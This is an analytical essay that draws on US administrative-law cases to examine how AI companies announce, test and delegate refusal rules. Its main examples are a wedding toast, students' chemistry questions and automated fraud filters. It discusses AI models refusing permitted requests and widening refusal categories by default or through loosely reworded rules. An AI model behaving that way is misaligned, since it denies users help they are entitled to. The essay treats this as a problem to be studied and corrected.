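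Caputo wants agencies to test for differences across "populations, case types, or contexts", but he mainly has in mind populations that discrimination law protects, which don't include chemistry students. For refusals, people's occupations and purposes probably matter at least as much. The developer can test for differences affecting students by writing questions typical of their courses, without knowing which users are students. It could use complaints about wrongful blocks to find other groups worth testing.

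The developer should also finalize the test set before training the update. Otherwise, staff who see the chemistry result could decide that the questions were never permitted and remove them. If they believe the policy should now forbid such questions, they are proposing a wider definition, and someone with the authority to approve it should decide.

Caputo doubts that an internal audit unit is enough, because it may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team it reviews. For agencies, he would add outside government auditors and a central office for the most important systems. A company could let outsiders write some of the questions and keep them secret, so nobody could train the model to pass.

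Replacing the secret questions regularly would make them harder to leak, but it would also make the results noisier. With 100 new questions each time and a true refusal rate of 5%, a group's measured rate would rise by at least 5 points about 7% of the time by chance. A developer tracking 50 such groups could expect three or four false alarms with every update. To reduce these, it could ask more questions per group or repeat the test before telling anyone.

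### Can many small updates avoid the threshold?

A developer could also stay under a 5-point threshold by moving in smaller steps. Suppose each update raises refusals of the students' questions by 4 points:

- Starting rate: 5%
- After the first update: 9%
- After the second: 13%
- After the fifth: 25%

No single update crosses the threshold, but the model ends up refusing a quarter of the questions. This could easily happen without anyone intending to evade the rule, since some classifiers change every day.

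The obvious remedy is to compare each update with the last version the company gave notice of. The second update would then require notice because it is 8 points above the starting rate. ReSI's limits on refusals work similarly. Caputo doesn't specify which version an agency should compare against, but his change log would at least let an auditor add up the changes.

### Urgent threats and people who evade the rules

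Notice and comment can take years. Caputo cites a recent federal limit on fine-particle air pollution, for which changing one number took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how the government might license powerful AI models and warns that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for such a fast-moving technology. A company that discovers a dangerous new ability in its model can't reasonably wait even 30 days for comments.

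An interim final rule would suit such cases better. The company would restrict the model immediately, explain why, invite comments and commit to a date for a revised rule. Anthropic's cryptanalysis ban took effect at once and came with an explanation, so it already resembles the first two steps. The record of federal agencies suggests that the comments and revision need a deadline, because interim rules otherwise tend to stay in place. An emergency restriction could lapse on that date unless someone approves it again.

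Urgency is one reason to skip advance notice, and the risk that people will evade the rule is another. ACUS, an independent agency that studies federal procedure, lists cases in which advance notice would defeat a rule's purpose among the typical uses of the good cause exemption. For refusals, the strength of this second reason depends on what people could get from the model before the rule takes effect. Advance warning of a ban on gambling advice would let people get a few more football betting tips, which would do little harm. If they instead got an attack on a widely used cipher, a later refusal rule could not undo it.

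Notice given when a restriction takes effect carries much less risk. Anyone who tries a prohibited request will discover the refusal anyway, so evaders learn little from a public announcement. A chemistry student needs to know that the model now refuses certain kinds of coursework and how to report a mistake, but she doesn't need the classifier's cut-off or the phrases that trigger it, which would mostly help people trying to get around it.

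## Can new prohibitions grow case by case?

A model regularly receives requests that nobody foresaw, and it has to answer or refuse each one on the spot, even though the company couldn't have announced a restriction in advance. Government agencies face a similar problem when a case arises that no rule covers. US law generally lets them create policy while deciding the case, so adjudication can partly substitute for rulemaking.

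The policy made in a single case can be small or large. In an example from Phillips (2021), an agency enforcing a ban on vehicles in a park could decide only that one particular object is a vehicle, or it could use the case to announce a multi-factor test for every object. For a refusal policy, the small decision would apply an existing category to a new case, while the test could easily widen the category's definition.

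### The stock purchases that no rule forbade

The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1947 Supreme Court decision. A 1935 law required companies that owned public utilities to reorganize on terms that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found "fair and equitable". While the SEC was considering a series of plans from one such company, Federal Water Service Corporation, sixteen of its officers and directors bought about 7.5% of its preferred stock on the open market. They wanted to protect their control of the company, and under the fourth plan their purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock.

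No statute, regulation or court decision prohibited these purchases, and the SEC did not question the buyers' good faith. But it refused to let them convert their shares as other stockholders could. It made them surrender the shares at cost plus interest, although an outsider who bought the same stock on the same day could keep the gain.

The SEC first relied on older court decisions about the duties of company managers. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the order, and held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. The SEC then reached the same result based on the purposes of the 1935 law and its own experience. Managers in a reorganization write the plan and can influence the share price, so they have the chance and the temptation to buy cheaply from the public. This time the Court upheld the order 5–2, though only four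 justices signed the opinion.

### The argument between Murphy and Jackson

Justice Frank Murphy wrote for the Court that agencies should set new standards through general rules "as much as possible". But he described three situations in which an agency may need to proceed case by case:

- It could not reasonably have foreseen the problem.
- It has too little experience of the problem to commit itself to a firm rule.
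- The problem is too specialized and varied for any general rule to capture.

Murphy also stressed that the SEC had to approve or reject the plan in front of it. The SEC could not approve a plan it thought unfair merely because it had failed to write a rule in time.

The managers objected that they had bought their shares before the new standard existed. Murphy replied that the first decision on any new question has a retroactive effect. He said a court should weigh the harm of applying a new standard to past conduct against the harm of a result that defeats the statute's purpose. He thought the danger to investors in this case could well outweigh the managers' lost profit.

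Justice Robert Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter. Jackson thought people should be able to find out what the law is before they act. He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that, by the majority's own account, the SEC had never faced. He also pointed out that the SEC had declined to adopt a general rule because a fixed rule might be unfair in other cases. The SEC could therefore take one manager's gains and overlook another's.

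Later events support Jackson on this point. *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"* (Lawson and Postell, 2023) quotes a 1951 appeals court decision which noted that the SEC had since rejected the rule and never applied it in a later reorganization. Apparently, only the managers in this case ever lost money under it.

### Two later limits

The Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969) concerned the agency that oversees union elections. In an earlier case involving Excelsior Underwear, the Board had announced that employers must give unions the names and addresses of eligible voters. It applied this requirement only to future elections, not to Excelsior's. When the Board later ordered Wyman-Gordon to supply such a list, the company refused.

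Six justices thought the Board was wrong to announce a general rule for the future in the Excelsior case without following the rulemaking procedure. A different majority of seven still upheld the order against Wyman-Gordon, four of them reasoning that the Board had directed the company, in its own case, to supply the list. An agency may therefore create a precedent by deciding a dispute, but its legal position is weak if it uses the dispute to announce a rule that it doesn't apply there.

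This limit helps ensure that someone has a reason to challenge a new prohibition. Counsel told the Supreme Court at oral argument that there had been no opportunity for judicial review in the Excelsior case, which the employer had won. An AI company could similarly avoid a challenge by answering one user's odd request and then setting its classifier to block all similar ones. The only user who knew about the decision would have no reason to complain, because she got what she wanted.

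*National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974) concerned buyers, the employees who purchase a company's supplies. A lower court had held that the Board needed a rulemaking before it could reverse its long-standing view that buyers were managers. The Supreme Court disagreed and left the choice of procedure mainly to the Board, but said relying on adjudication could sometimes be an abuse of discretion. It also noted that nobody had shown serious harm from relying on the old decisions, and that the Board was not imposing fines, damages or new liability for things people had done in good faith.

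### Should agencies have this power at all?

Lawson and Postell think courts have read *Chenery* far too broadly. They argue that Congress can give an agency only powers that Congress itself has, and that Congress can deprive people of life, liberty or property only through general rules for the future. On this view, Congress cannot authorize an agency to invent a standard and use it in the same case to take someone's property. They base the argument on their reading of the Constitution's original meaning, exclude decisions about government benefits, and concede that it isn't conclusive.

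Lawson and Postell's practical examples may be more persuasive. The Drug Enforcement Administration can revoke a pharmacy's registration for ignoring "red flags" that suggest drug abuse, but it has declined to publish a list of them. They cite a 2022 report from George Washington University, which found that the red flags keep changing and that pharmacies have become reluctant to fill prescriptions for drugs that treat opioid addiction. When people can't tell what a prohibition covers, they also avoid things it allows, which in this case makes it harder for patients to fill valid prescriptions.

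*Chenery II Revisited* (Deacon, 2024) replies that some policymaking by adjudication is inevitable. An agency has to decide the cases that come before it, give reasons and treat similar cases consistently. Because a reason usually covers more than one case, it becomes a policy. An agency could avoid this only by answering yes or no without explanation, which would be worse for everyone. Deacon accepts that rulemaking may often be better, but he doesn't want courts to insist on it. He would instead require agencies to justify applying a new policy to the people already before them, and to consider milder options such as an order that covers only future conduct.

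This is a good defense of agencies that explain their decisions and follow their own precedents, but it gives much less support to a system that does neither.

### Why criminal law is stricter

Courts allow far less surprise when the result is a criminal conviction. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students sat down in a whites-only restaurant in a South Carolina drugstore and stayed after the manager asked them to leave. State law made it a crime to enter someone's land after the owner had given notice not to. Nobody had told the students to stay out, but South Carolina's highest court read the law to cover people who refuse to leave.

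The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions. The law's wording was narrow and precise, and the students could not have foreseen that a court would later broaden it. The Constitution's guarantee of due process therefore barred the state from applying the new reading to them.

The managers in *Chenery* lost a profit but got their money back with interest, while the students faced a criminal record. How much surprise is acceptable seems to depend heavily on what the person stands to lose. This matters for AI companies too, because they can do more to users than refuse their requests.

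### A wedding toast

Suppose a policy forbids impersonating a real person without that person's consent. The people who wrote it were thinking of scammers and fake celebrity endorsements. A woman gives the model some of her late grandfather's letters and asks for a toast in his voice to read at her sister's wedding. The model refuses because he can't consent, even though nobody at the wedding would be fooled.

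The table compares this refusal with the SEC's decision.

| Feature of adjudication | The SEC in *Chenery* | The model's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A concrete case | A particular company, plan and set of purchases | A particular speaker, text and audience |
| Reasons | A written explanation that a court could test | Perhaps one sentence, which may not reflect what caused the refusal |
| A public record | An official order | A private conversation |
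| Precedent | A decision to follow or explain departing from | None, so the next user may get a different answer |
| Appeal | Review by the courts | Another attempt or a feedback button |

Deciding from a concrete case has an advantage, because the model knows who will hear the toast and no one drafting the policy could have known that. Murphy's three reasons for deciding case by case also all apply. But most of the conditions Deacon's defense depends on may be missing.

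An official who misjudges one application affects one applicant, but a single model serves millions of people. If it tends to refuse toasts like this one, it will refuse many of them from its first day in use. That tendency works much like a general rule, although nobody has stated it or knows it exists.

The company could apply the principle from the 1943 decision. If the woman complains, staff would check whether the reason recorded at the time supports the refusal. If it doesn't, they would lift the block, even if they can think of a better reason. They could still make a new decision based on that reason, with a name and date attached, as the SEC did on its second attempt.

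### Refusing a request or penalizing a user

The woman loses some time because of the refusal, but she can write the toast herself or try another company's model. If the company also suspends her account for attempted impersonation, she may lose years of saved work over a reading of the policy she could not have predicted.

The early history of the Federal Trade Commission suggests a way to treat the two differently. Congress let the agency act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without first defining them in rules. A vague standard does less damage when the first consequence of breaking it is a warning, and for about the agency's first fifty years, Lawson and Postell explain, all it could do on its own authority was order a business to stop. They think this limit best explains why Congress gave it such broad power.

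A refusal can serve as that warning only if the user understands it. The woman might reword her request twice, assuming the model had misunderstood, and a monitoring system could count this as an attempt to evade the safeguards. The risk is greater where a company can penalize an account on suspicion alone, as Anthropic's revised policy allows, because the model's unusual reading of a clause could itself create the suspicion.

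A promise not to penalize requests that the rules allowed at the time should therefore also protect her until the company publishes the new reading. It would not protect people who ask for help with a nerve agent, because the existing text plainly prohibits those requests. *Bouie* likewise protects people only from expansions they could not have foreseen.

### Do different judges read a rule the same way?

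If a company lets models settle new cases, similar requests should at least get similar answers. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested how far language models agree on what a rule requires. They turned 56 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution into rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They then had the models judge whether chatbot responses complied with these rules, using 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The experiment did not measure how often models refuse.

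They measured disagreement as entropy. If a share *p* of the judges says yes, the entropy in bits is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For a panel of ten judges, this gives:

- 10–0: 0 bits
- 9–1: about 0.47 bits
- 7–3: about 0.88 bits
- 5–5: 1 bit

One dissenter among ten judges raises the entropy to almost half its maximum. The entropy is the same whether the other nine say the response complies or breaks the rule, so it measures how divided the judges are but not which side is right.

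The first panel had five open models. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations tested. For two of those rules, there was disagreement on more than 85% of the conversations, including one that required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

He and colleagues then took the five rules that divided this panel most and told all the models to interpret them by the same method. The researchers tried twelve methods adapted from those judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. The models' disagreement was usually at or near its highest when they were given no method. But no method worked for every rule, and for the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve reduced disagreement on balance.

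When the narrow and broad methods led to opposite answers, the answers models gave without instructions more often matched the broad one, although for a few rules most models leaned the other way. A broad reading of a prohibition usually means more refusals, so a model that decides new cases without guidance may widen refusal categories by default. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

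### Rewriting rules until the judges agree

In a second experiment, He and colleagues changed the rules instead. They had one model use each of the twelve methods in turn, acting as twelve interpreters. A smaller model rewrote five of the rules these interpreters disagreed on most. The table shows the best revisions and the average entropy across the 5,000 conversations.

| The response originally had to… | The revised rule says it must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
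|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
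| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

With twelve interpreters, the average would be 0.413 if every conversation had one dissenter. An average of 0.033 corresponds to one dissenter on about 8% of conversations.

These are large improvements, and most of the seven people who compared the texts thought the revisions kept the original meaning. In the first row, though, the judges may agree more partly because the new rule is easier to satisfy. A pancake recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so a strict reader would say it breaks the original rule, while every reader would pass it under the revision.

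Another version of the method went badly wrong. It prompted the model that rewrote the rules instead of training it, and chose whichever revision produced the least disagreement. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand that every response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", a rule that produces little disagreement because judges can easily tell whether an answer contains a song. He and colleagues found that this version sometimes tailored a rule to the few examples it had seen, and they conclude that people should review the rules at the end of the process.

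### Building policy from decided cases

Courts also keep decisions consistent by recording earlier ones and requiring judges to follow them. Several researchers have proposed this for AI. He and colleagues mention *Case Law Grounding* (2024) by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, in which people or models decide a new case by consulting similar past decisions. *Case Repositories*, a related proposal from 2023, describes how to build a collection of cases. Experts identify the features that matter in questions people might ask an AI system, a language model varies those features, and members of the public judge the results.

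The wedding toast shows how such a collection could improve a policy. Suppose staff review three requests under the impersonation clause:

1. The woman asks for a toast in her late grandfather's voice. Staff allow it because the guests know he is dead.
2. A man asks for a letter in his late father's voice to send to the father's bank. Staff refuse because the bank would believe it.
3. An office worker asks for a joke speech in her boss's voice for his retirement party. Staff allow it because everyone will know who wrote it.

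After three cases, it is fairly clear that deception matters more than consent. The drafters can narrow the clause to cover only impersonation that is likely to deceive someone. Murphy thought an agency might need experience with cases like these before committing to a rule.

A collection that leaves out the reasons could have the opposite effect. If an early reviewer had refused the toast and recorded only "dead person's voice: refuse", a program looking for similar cases might apply that label to a history teacher's request for a speech in the style of Abraham Lincoln. Each new refusal would then become a precedent for the next. The moderation systems described earlier, which learn from labelled cases, have this weakness if nobody records why a case received its label.

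Precedents also need a way to change. Deacon notes that an agency may depart from an earlier decision if it explains why, and that people in later cases can ask it to do so. The National Labor Relations Board invites outside briefs in important cases and publishes a guide to its precedents, according to Lawson and Postell. An AI company could publish paraphrased requests with its decisions and reasons, much as Meta's Oversight Board publishes rulings on social media posts. Users could then cite those decisions when they think a model has treated them inconsistently.

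### Does agreement make a prohibition legitimate?

Suppose the company shows the woman's request to ten judge models and all ten classify it as impersonation. Their agreement is evidence that the clause has a stable meaning, at least to those models. If they had split 5–5, the answer she received would have depended largely on which model read her request, and the company would have had good reason to rewrite the clause before enforcing it.

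But unanimous judges can all be wrong. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and the twelve interpreters in the rewriting experiment were a single model with different instructions. A rule to refuse everything would produce perfect agreement. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments do not guarantee that a rule matches what its makers intended.

Consistent verdicts also don't authorize a new prohibition. Congress had passed a law telling the SEC to decide what was fair, and Murphy and Jackson argued about whether that was enough. Neither treated agreement among the commissioners as a substitute for that law. If the people who approved the impersonation clause meant to stop deception, the company doesn't have their approval for a wider ban just because ten verdicts against a wedding toast match. Someone with the power to change the policy would have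 to adopt that ban, and could use the verdicts only as evidence of how models will read it.

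## How much of the decision can be delegated to a machine?

The person with power to change a policy could also approve prohibitions before anyone knows what they will be, by specifying which kinds software may add. Congress does something similar when it lets an agency ban drugs that nobody has invented yet. US law puts conditions on such delegations. Like notice and comment, these conditions bind the government rather than AI developers, but both face the problem of letting someone act quickly without letting them choose the goal.

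### What a delegation must contain

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress can't delegate that power. Congress may still let an agency work out the details of a law if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a phrase from a 1928 case. The Court checks that Congress has made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. Courts and the public should be able to tell whether the agency has stayed within those limits. Congress must give more guidance when it grants an agency broader power.

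This requirement rarely invalidates a delegation of power. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls it "remarkably lax". The Court has struck down statutes for violating it only twice, both times in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy. The Court has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates.

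The Supreme Court (2025) could have tightened the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* but kept the old one. The case was about a fund that subsidizes communications services for rural areas, low-income people, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Phone companies pay into it at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every quarter, which was 25.2% of the relevant revenue in early 2022. The challengers objected that Congress had set no maximum, but the Court upheld the scheme 6–3.

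Justice Elena Kagan's opinion is useful for writing limits for software. Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the challengers read as only a minimum. Kagan read it as a maximum too. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people hasn't followed the instructions if he orders 500 boxes of pizza.

She also rejected the idea that only a number can limit an agency. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would set a numerical limit without restraining the agency. A company would make the same mistake if it let software add any refusal category that blocks less than 0.01% of sessions, because the software could ban number theory and still stay under that limit.

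Congress had described the subsidized service as "evolving". In the 1990s the FCC debated whether to pay for touch-tone phones, and it has since decided to help pay for Wi-Fi on school buses. Kagan saw no problem with this, because the FCC has to apply the same criteria each time. A service must be essential, affordable and already in use by most residential customers.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought Congress had let the FCC decide what universal service meant. He quoted the FCC's long-standing view that it must consider every criterion but a service need not meet each one. Kagan replied that all the criteria are mandatory. Gorsuch had other objections, including the lack of a cap, but his objection about the criteria matters most for a policy that software will apply. If a program may trade the criteria off against each other, it can justify almost any new category by giving more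 weight to whichever criteria it meets.

### Temporary bans on new drugs

The closest legal parallel to a fast-growing list of refusal categories is the federal list of controlled drugs, which the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts into five schedules. As the Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991) explains, adding a drug to a schedule typically took 6 to 12 months. Traffickers used the delay to sell "designer drugs", which had similar effects to listed drugs but a slightly different chemical composition, so the schedules didn't cover them.

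In 1984 Congress gave the attorney general a faster route, which let him list a drug temporarily if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The table compares the two routes at the time of *Touby*.

| | Permanent listing | Temporary listing |
|---|---|---|
| Factors to consider | Eight | Three |
| Role of the health secretary | Evaluates the drug and can veto the listing | Can comment |
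| Role of the public | Notice, comments and a hearing | 30 days' notice |
| Direct challenge in court | Yes | No |
| Duration | No fixed end | One year, plus six months if the permanent process has begun |

A temporary order can now last longer, up to two years with a possible extension of up to one year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the current law. It still requires 30 days' notice. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, a temporary order also ends when the permanent process concludes.

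Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had a working drug laboratory in their home. Prosecutors charged them with making "Euphoria", which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had listed temporarily and later listed permanently. The Toubys argued that Congress had given the attorney general too much power to define crimes. The Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed to the factors that he had to consider:

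- the drug's history and current pattern of abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of the abuse
- any risk to public health

For Schedule I, he also had to find that the drug had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety for use under medical supervision. The Court left open whether criminal prohibitions need more specific guidance than other rules, because these restrictions were enough either way.

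The Toubys also complained that nobody could challenge a temporary order directly in court. O'Connor answered that the statute only postponed such challenges, by up to 18 months, and that a defendant could contest the order at trial in the meantime. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, went further in a concurrence, arguing that the Constitution requires this chance to contest the order because a court must be able to check that the official followed Congress's instructions before anyone goes to prison. He added that due process may limit how far one official can both make the rules and prosecute people for breaking them.

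The invented clause on forged references would have passed part of this test, since thousands of forged requests in a week are good evidence of a current pattern of abuse. But it would have failed any equivalent of "no accepted medical use", because most reference letters were legitimate. If the program had needed to make such a finding before acting, it would have had to narrow or drop the clause.

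### Banning a class before testing its members

In February 2018 the DEA used its temporary power on a whole class of drugs. Each time it had listed one variant of fentanyl, a very strong opioid, traffickers had moved to another. The new order covered any substance that differs from fentanyl by specified changes to the molecule, including variants that nobody had made yet.

Congress repeatedly extended the DEA's temporary ban, which lasted more than seven years before the HALT Fentanyl Act put the class permanently in Schedule I in July 2025. The DEA could not have extended the ban that long by itself, and Congress had to vote again each time it was due to expire.

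Critics of the class ban objected that a similar structure does not guarantee a similar effect. Some variants may do nothing, and some may block opioids, as the overdose treatment naloxone does. Schedule I status makes research harder, so it can delay the discovery that a substance is harmless or useful. Civil rights groups also opposed long prison sentences for substances that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Supporters answered that testing each variant before banning it would mean waiting for people to die from it.

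A refusal category built from examples of abuse is open to the same objection as a drug ban based on chemical structure, since a student's question about explosives may share most of its vocabulary with a bomb-maker's. The supporters' reply is much weaker here, because testing a new drug takes months of laboratory work, while a company can test a proposed clause on a thousand harmless requests with similar wording in minutes. There is no good reason to let software ban a class of requests without this test, except perhaps when the danger is so great that even minutes matter.

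### Taking advice and handing over the decision

Lawyers call it subdelegation when an agency passes on some of the power Congress gave it. *Touby* was a simple case because the statute let the attorney general delegate to anyone in his department. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, faced a harder case in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004).

Congress had told the FCC to decide which network parts established local phone companies must share with new competitors. The FCC made a provisional national ruling about switches, the equipment that routes calls, and let state regulators make exceptions. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC to step in, but the FCC didn't promise to respond.

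Judge Stephen Williams held that this was unlawful. Agency officials may generally delegate decisions to their subordinates, because the agency remains responsible, but they need authorization from Congress to delegate to outsiders, including state governments. When outsiders decide, the public can't easily tell whom to hold responsible, and the outsiders may pursue their own goals.

Williams did allow an agency to use outside help in ways that leave the decision with the agency:

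- It can make someone else's approval a condition of its own. Officials at a national seashore, for example, gave vehicle permits only to people who already had one from the neighbouring town.
- It can have outsiders collect facts.
- It can ask for advice, as long as it doesn't merely "rubber-stamp" what it receives.

Matthew Stephenson, who clerked for Williams that term, observes in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2021) that the FCC defended its plan mainly by arguing that the states knew their local markets better, and that Williams never answered this argument. Williams apparently thought it more important to have the responsible agency decide than the best-informed one. In Stephenson's reading, the plan might have been lawful if the states had made recommendations and the FCC had ruled on each, even if it accepted nearly all of them. He concedes that it is hard to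 say when heavy reliance on advice becomes a rubber stamp.

*Consumers' Research* favors an approver that rarely objects. A private company, owned by an association of phone carriers, prepares the forecasts that determine the quarterly rate, and the challengers said the FCC approved them without scrutiny. Kagan answered that how often the FCC changes the figures doesn't matter legally, as long as they can't take effect without its approval. An agency might rarely object because it has already discussed the figures informally, or because its rules leave the company little to decide.

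That second explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but much less so for a new refusal category, where the software has to choose what counts as fraud or impersonation. An AI company should therefore aim higher than the legal minimum. It could occasionally mix a badly flawed clause, such as a ban on all letters of complaint, in with the software's real proposals. An employee who approves 200 proposals out of 200 may have been working with very good software, but approving the flawed clause would show that the employee had not been reading the proposals.

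It isn't obvious whether software counts as a subordinate or an outsider. A company can reconfigure its own program or turn it off, so the program looks like a subordinate. But Williams trusted delegation to subordinates because responsibility stays with the agency. It stays there only if a person accepts it, since a program can't be disciplined or questioned by a board. It is safer to treat the program's proposals as advice unless a named employee has agreed in advance to answer for what it does.

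### Does machine learning fit the doctrine?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that Congress could lawfully authorize an agency to make rules by algorithm. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A delegation is valid if it contains an intelligible principle, which is a kind of goal.
2. A machine-learning system can't work without an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximize or minimize.
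3. People choose that function, because the system can't choose it for itself.
4. If a goal as vague as "the public interest" is good enough for the courts, a precise and measurable one must be too.

They also doubted that machine learning could write rules directly, because it only makes predictions and many choices in a rule depend on values. Instead, they imagined an agency such as the workplace safety regulator building a simulation of employers. Human programmers would write several possible regulations, and the system would pick the one that best met the regulator's goal.

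This reading of nondelegation law is hard to fault, given how little the courts demand. But systems such as ITERALIGN now write their own principles, so people no longer have to supply the list of options. People also often give a language model its goal in ordinary English, such as "avoid harmful answers", which nobody has translated into a function. The model was trained to maximize something, but probably not the purpose of this particular policy.

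A precise goal can also be the wrong one. The system that ended up demanding a song or rhyme in every response had a measurable objective, and so does ReSI when it picks the safest version of a model that passes its checks. In both cases an outsider could verify that the software did what its designers asked, but the intelligible-principle test was never meant for judging whether the designers asked for the right thing.

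### Programmers who change the rules unawares

People can distort a policy too, without meaning to. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes the computer system that Colorado introduced in September 2004 to decide who received food stamps, welfare and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). Within a few years it had made hundreds of thousands of mistakes. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

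Many of the errors came from programmers who had translated hundreds of rules into code incorrectly. Citron gives the example of a federal law that limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, but with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. Anyone who relied on an exception would then lose benefits under a rule that no legislature or agency had adopted.

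The people affected couldn't tell whether the system had the wrong rule or the wrong facts about them. Citron suspects that the invalid rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less spectacular. In a summary of a talk on the same work, Citron concludes that programmers in effect get "vast" discretion over policy that nobody can effectively review.

In Colorado, the state's own programmers entered the policy into the system, while a private contractor built the part that applied it. Applying Williams's distinction between subordinates and outsiders would therefore not have revealed the problem. The agencies remained formally responsible, but their officials didn't know what they were responsible for.

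Newer classifiers that read a policy in plain English avoid some of this translation, but someone still condenses the policy into a prompt, picks the examples and sets the cut-off. Suppose the approved rule forbids "helping someone deceive an employer or landlord with a false reference". An engineer who wants a shorter prompt writes "no fake references", and the classifier begins to block a novelist whose character forges one. The engineer has changed the policy, probably without realizing it.

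A company could catch such changes by showing the people who approved the rule a sample of what the classifier blocks. They don't need to read the code or the prompt to say whether they meant to forbid the novelist's request.

### Conditions for delegating to software

These cases and failures suggest five conditions for letting software add prohibitions. Regulators of medical software already approve some changes in advance under similar conditions. The table applies the five conditions to a hypothetical program that updates a company's fraud filter.

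| Condition | Closest legal model | For the fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | "Sufficient" funds for universal service | Stop messages that use a false identity to obtain money or personal data |
| A bounded domain | The findings required for Schedule I | New kinds of scam message only, and only if few legitimate users would lose access |
| A named person | The attorney general, or an official acting for him | One employee who answers for every addition and can remove it |
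| A sunset (a date on which the addition lapses) | One year plus six months in *Touby* | Two weeks, unless the employee renews it |
| Review | A defendant's right to contest the order | A blocked user can argue that the clause exceeds its purpose, and a different employee decides |

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Consumers' Research* supports two of these. He worries about independent agencies, whose heads the president can't freely dismiss, because voters don't know whom to blame for a bad rule. A user blocked by an unsupervised program has much the same problem. He also notes that courts presume Congress has not given an agency power over major questions unless Congress clearly says so. A company could adopt a similar presumption, so that permission to update the fraud filter would not include permission to ban gambling advice.

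The sunset should be much shorter than the one for drugs, since software works on a far larger scale. The clause on forged references wrongly blocked 4,700 letters a week. If traffic stayed constant and nobody intervened, the total would depend on the time limit:

- Two weeks: 9,400 letters
- One year, the original limit for temporary drug listings: about 244,000
- Two years, today's limit before any extension: about 489,000

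The FCC's quarterly rate counts as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing it. The Court accepted this because the FCC has already reviewed the figures by then. No such review has happened when a program activates a clause by itself, so the clause should end if nobody responds. The fentanyl extensions show that a temporary ban can be renewed out of habit, so the employee should have to look at new evidence before each renewal.

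A lapsed clause can leave traces in a model trained on the conversations it blocked, as with the cover letters in the earlier example. A test for material changes might detect this, but it would be simpler to keep such conversations out of the training data until a person has permanently approved the clause.

### Is "prevent harm" specific enough?

Suppose a company gives its software a single instruction to add whatever categories are needed to prevent harm. A court might well accept an instruction this broad from Congress, because the Court has accepted "public interest" and "imminent hazard to the public safety". But the Court read those phrases in the context of their statutes. It has said that "public interest" in a regulatory law takes its meaning from the law's purposes and doesn't cover the general welfare. In *Touby*, the statute that used "imminent hazard" also listed factors to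 consider and required findings. A bare instruction to prevent harm has no such context and looks more like the general aims that the Court found insufficient in 1935.

One way to test an instruction is to look for requests that it would stop the software from banning. Under "prevent harm", these are difficult to find:

- Kitchen knives can injure people.
- A football fan who gets betting tips may lose money.
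- A cover letter can contain a lie.
- A good mathematician may one day break a cipher.

Each of these harms is real, if sometimes remote, so a program could ban help with all four and still be following its instructions. "Prevent harm" sets a minimum for how much the program must refuse, but no limit on how much it may refuse.

The history behind *U.S. Telecom* suggests that the obvious repair, writing "prevent serious harm", won't be enough. Congress had told the FCC to consider whether new phone companies would be "impaired" without access to an established company's equipment. The FCC first counted any increase in their costs, however small. The Supreme Court required "some limiting standard, rationally related to the goals of the Act". The FCC then required that the lack of access "materially" diminish a newcomer's ability to compete, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that standard too. Even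 a larger cost was the wrong kind if any new business in any market would face it. Congress was concerned with costs that arise where competition would be wasteful, as when a newcomer would have to build a second phone network.

"Serious" has the same weakness as "materially". It raises the amount of harm required without identifying which harms a refusal is supposed to prevent. Car crashes are serious, but refusing to explain how to parallel park would prevent very few of them. The relevant harm is what the model's answer would add beyond what the person could easily do without it. A usable instruction also has to account for what people lose when the model refuses, or the software will treat every refusal as harmless.

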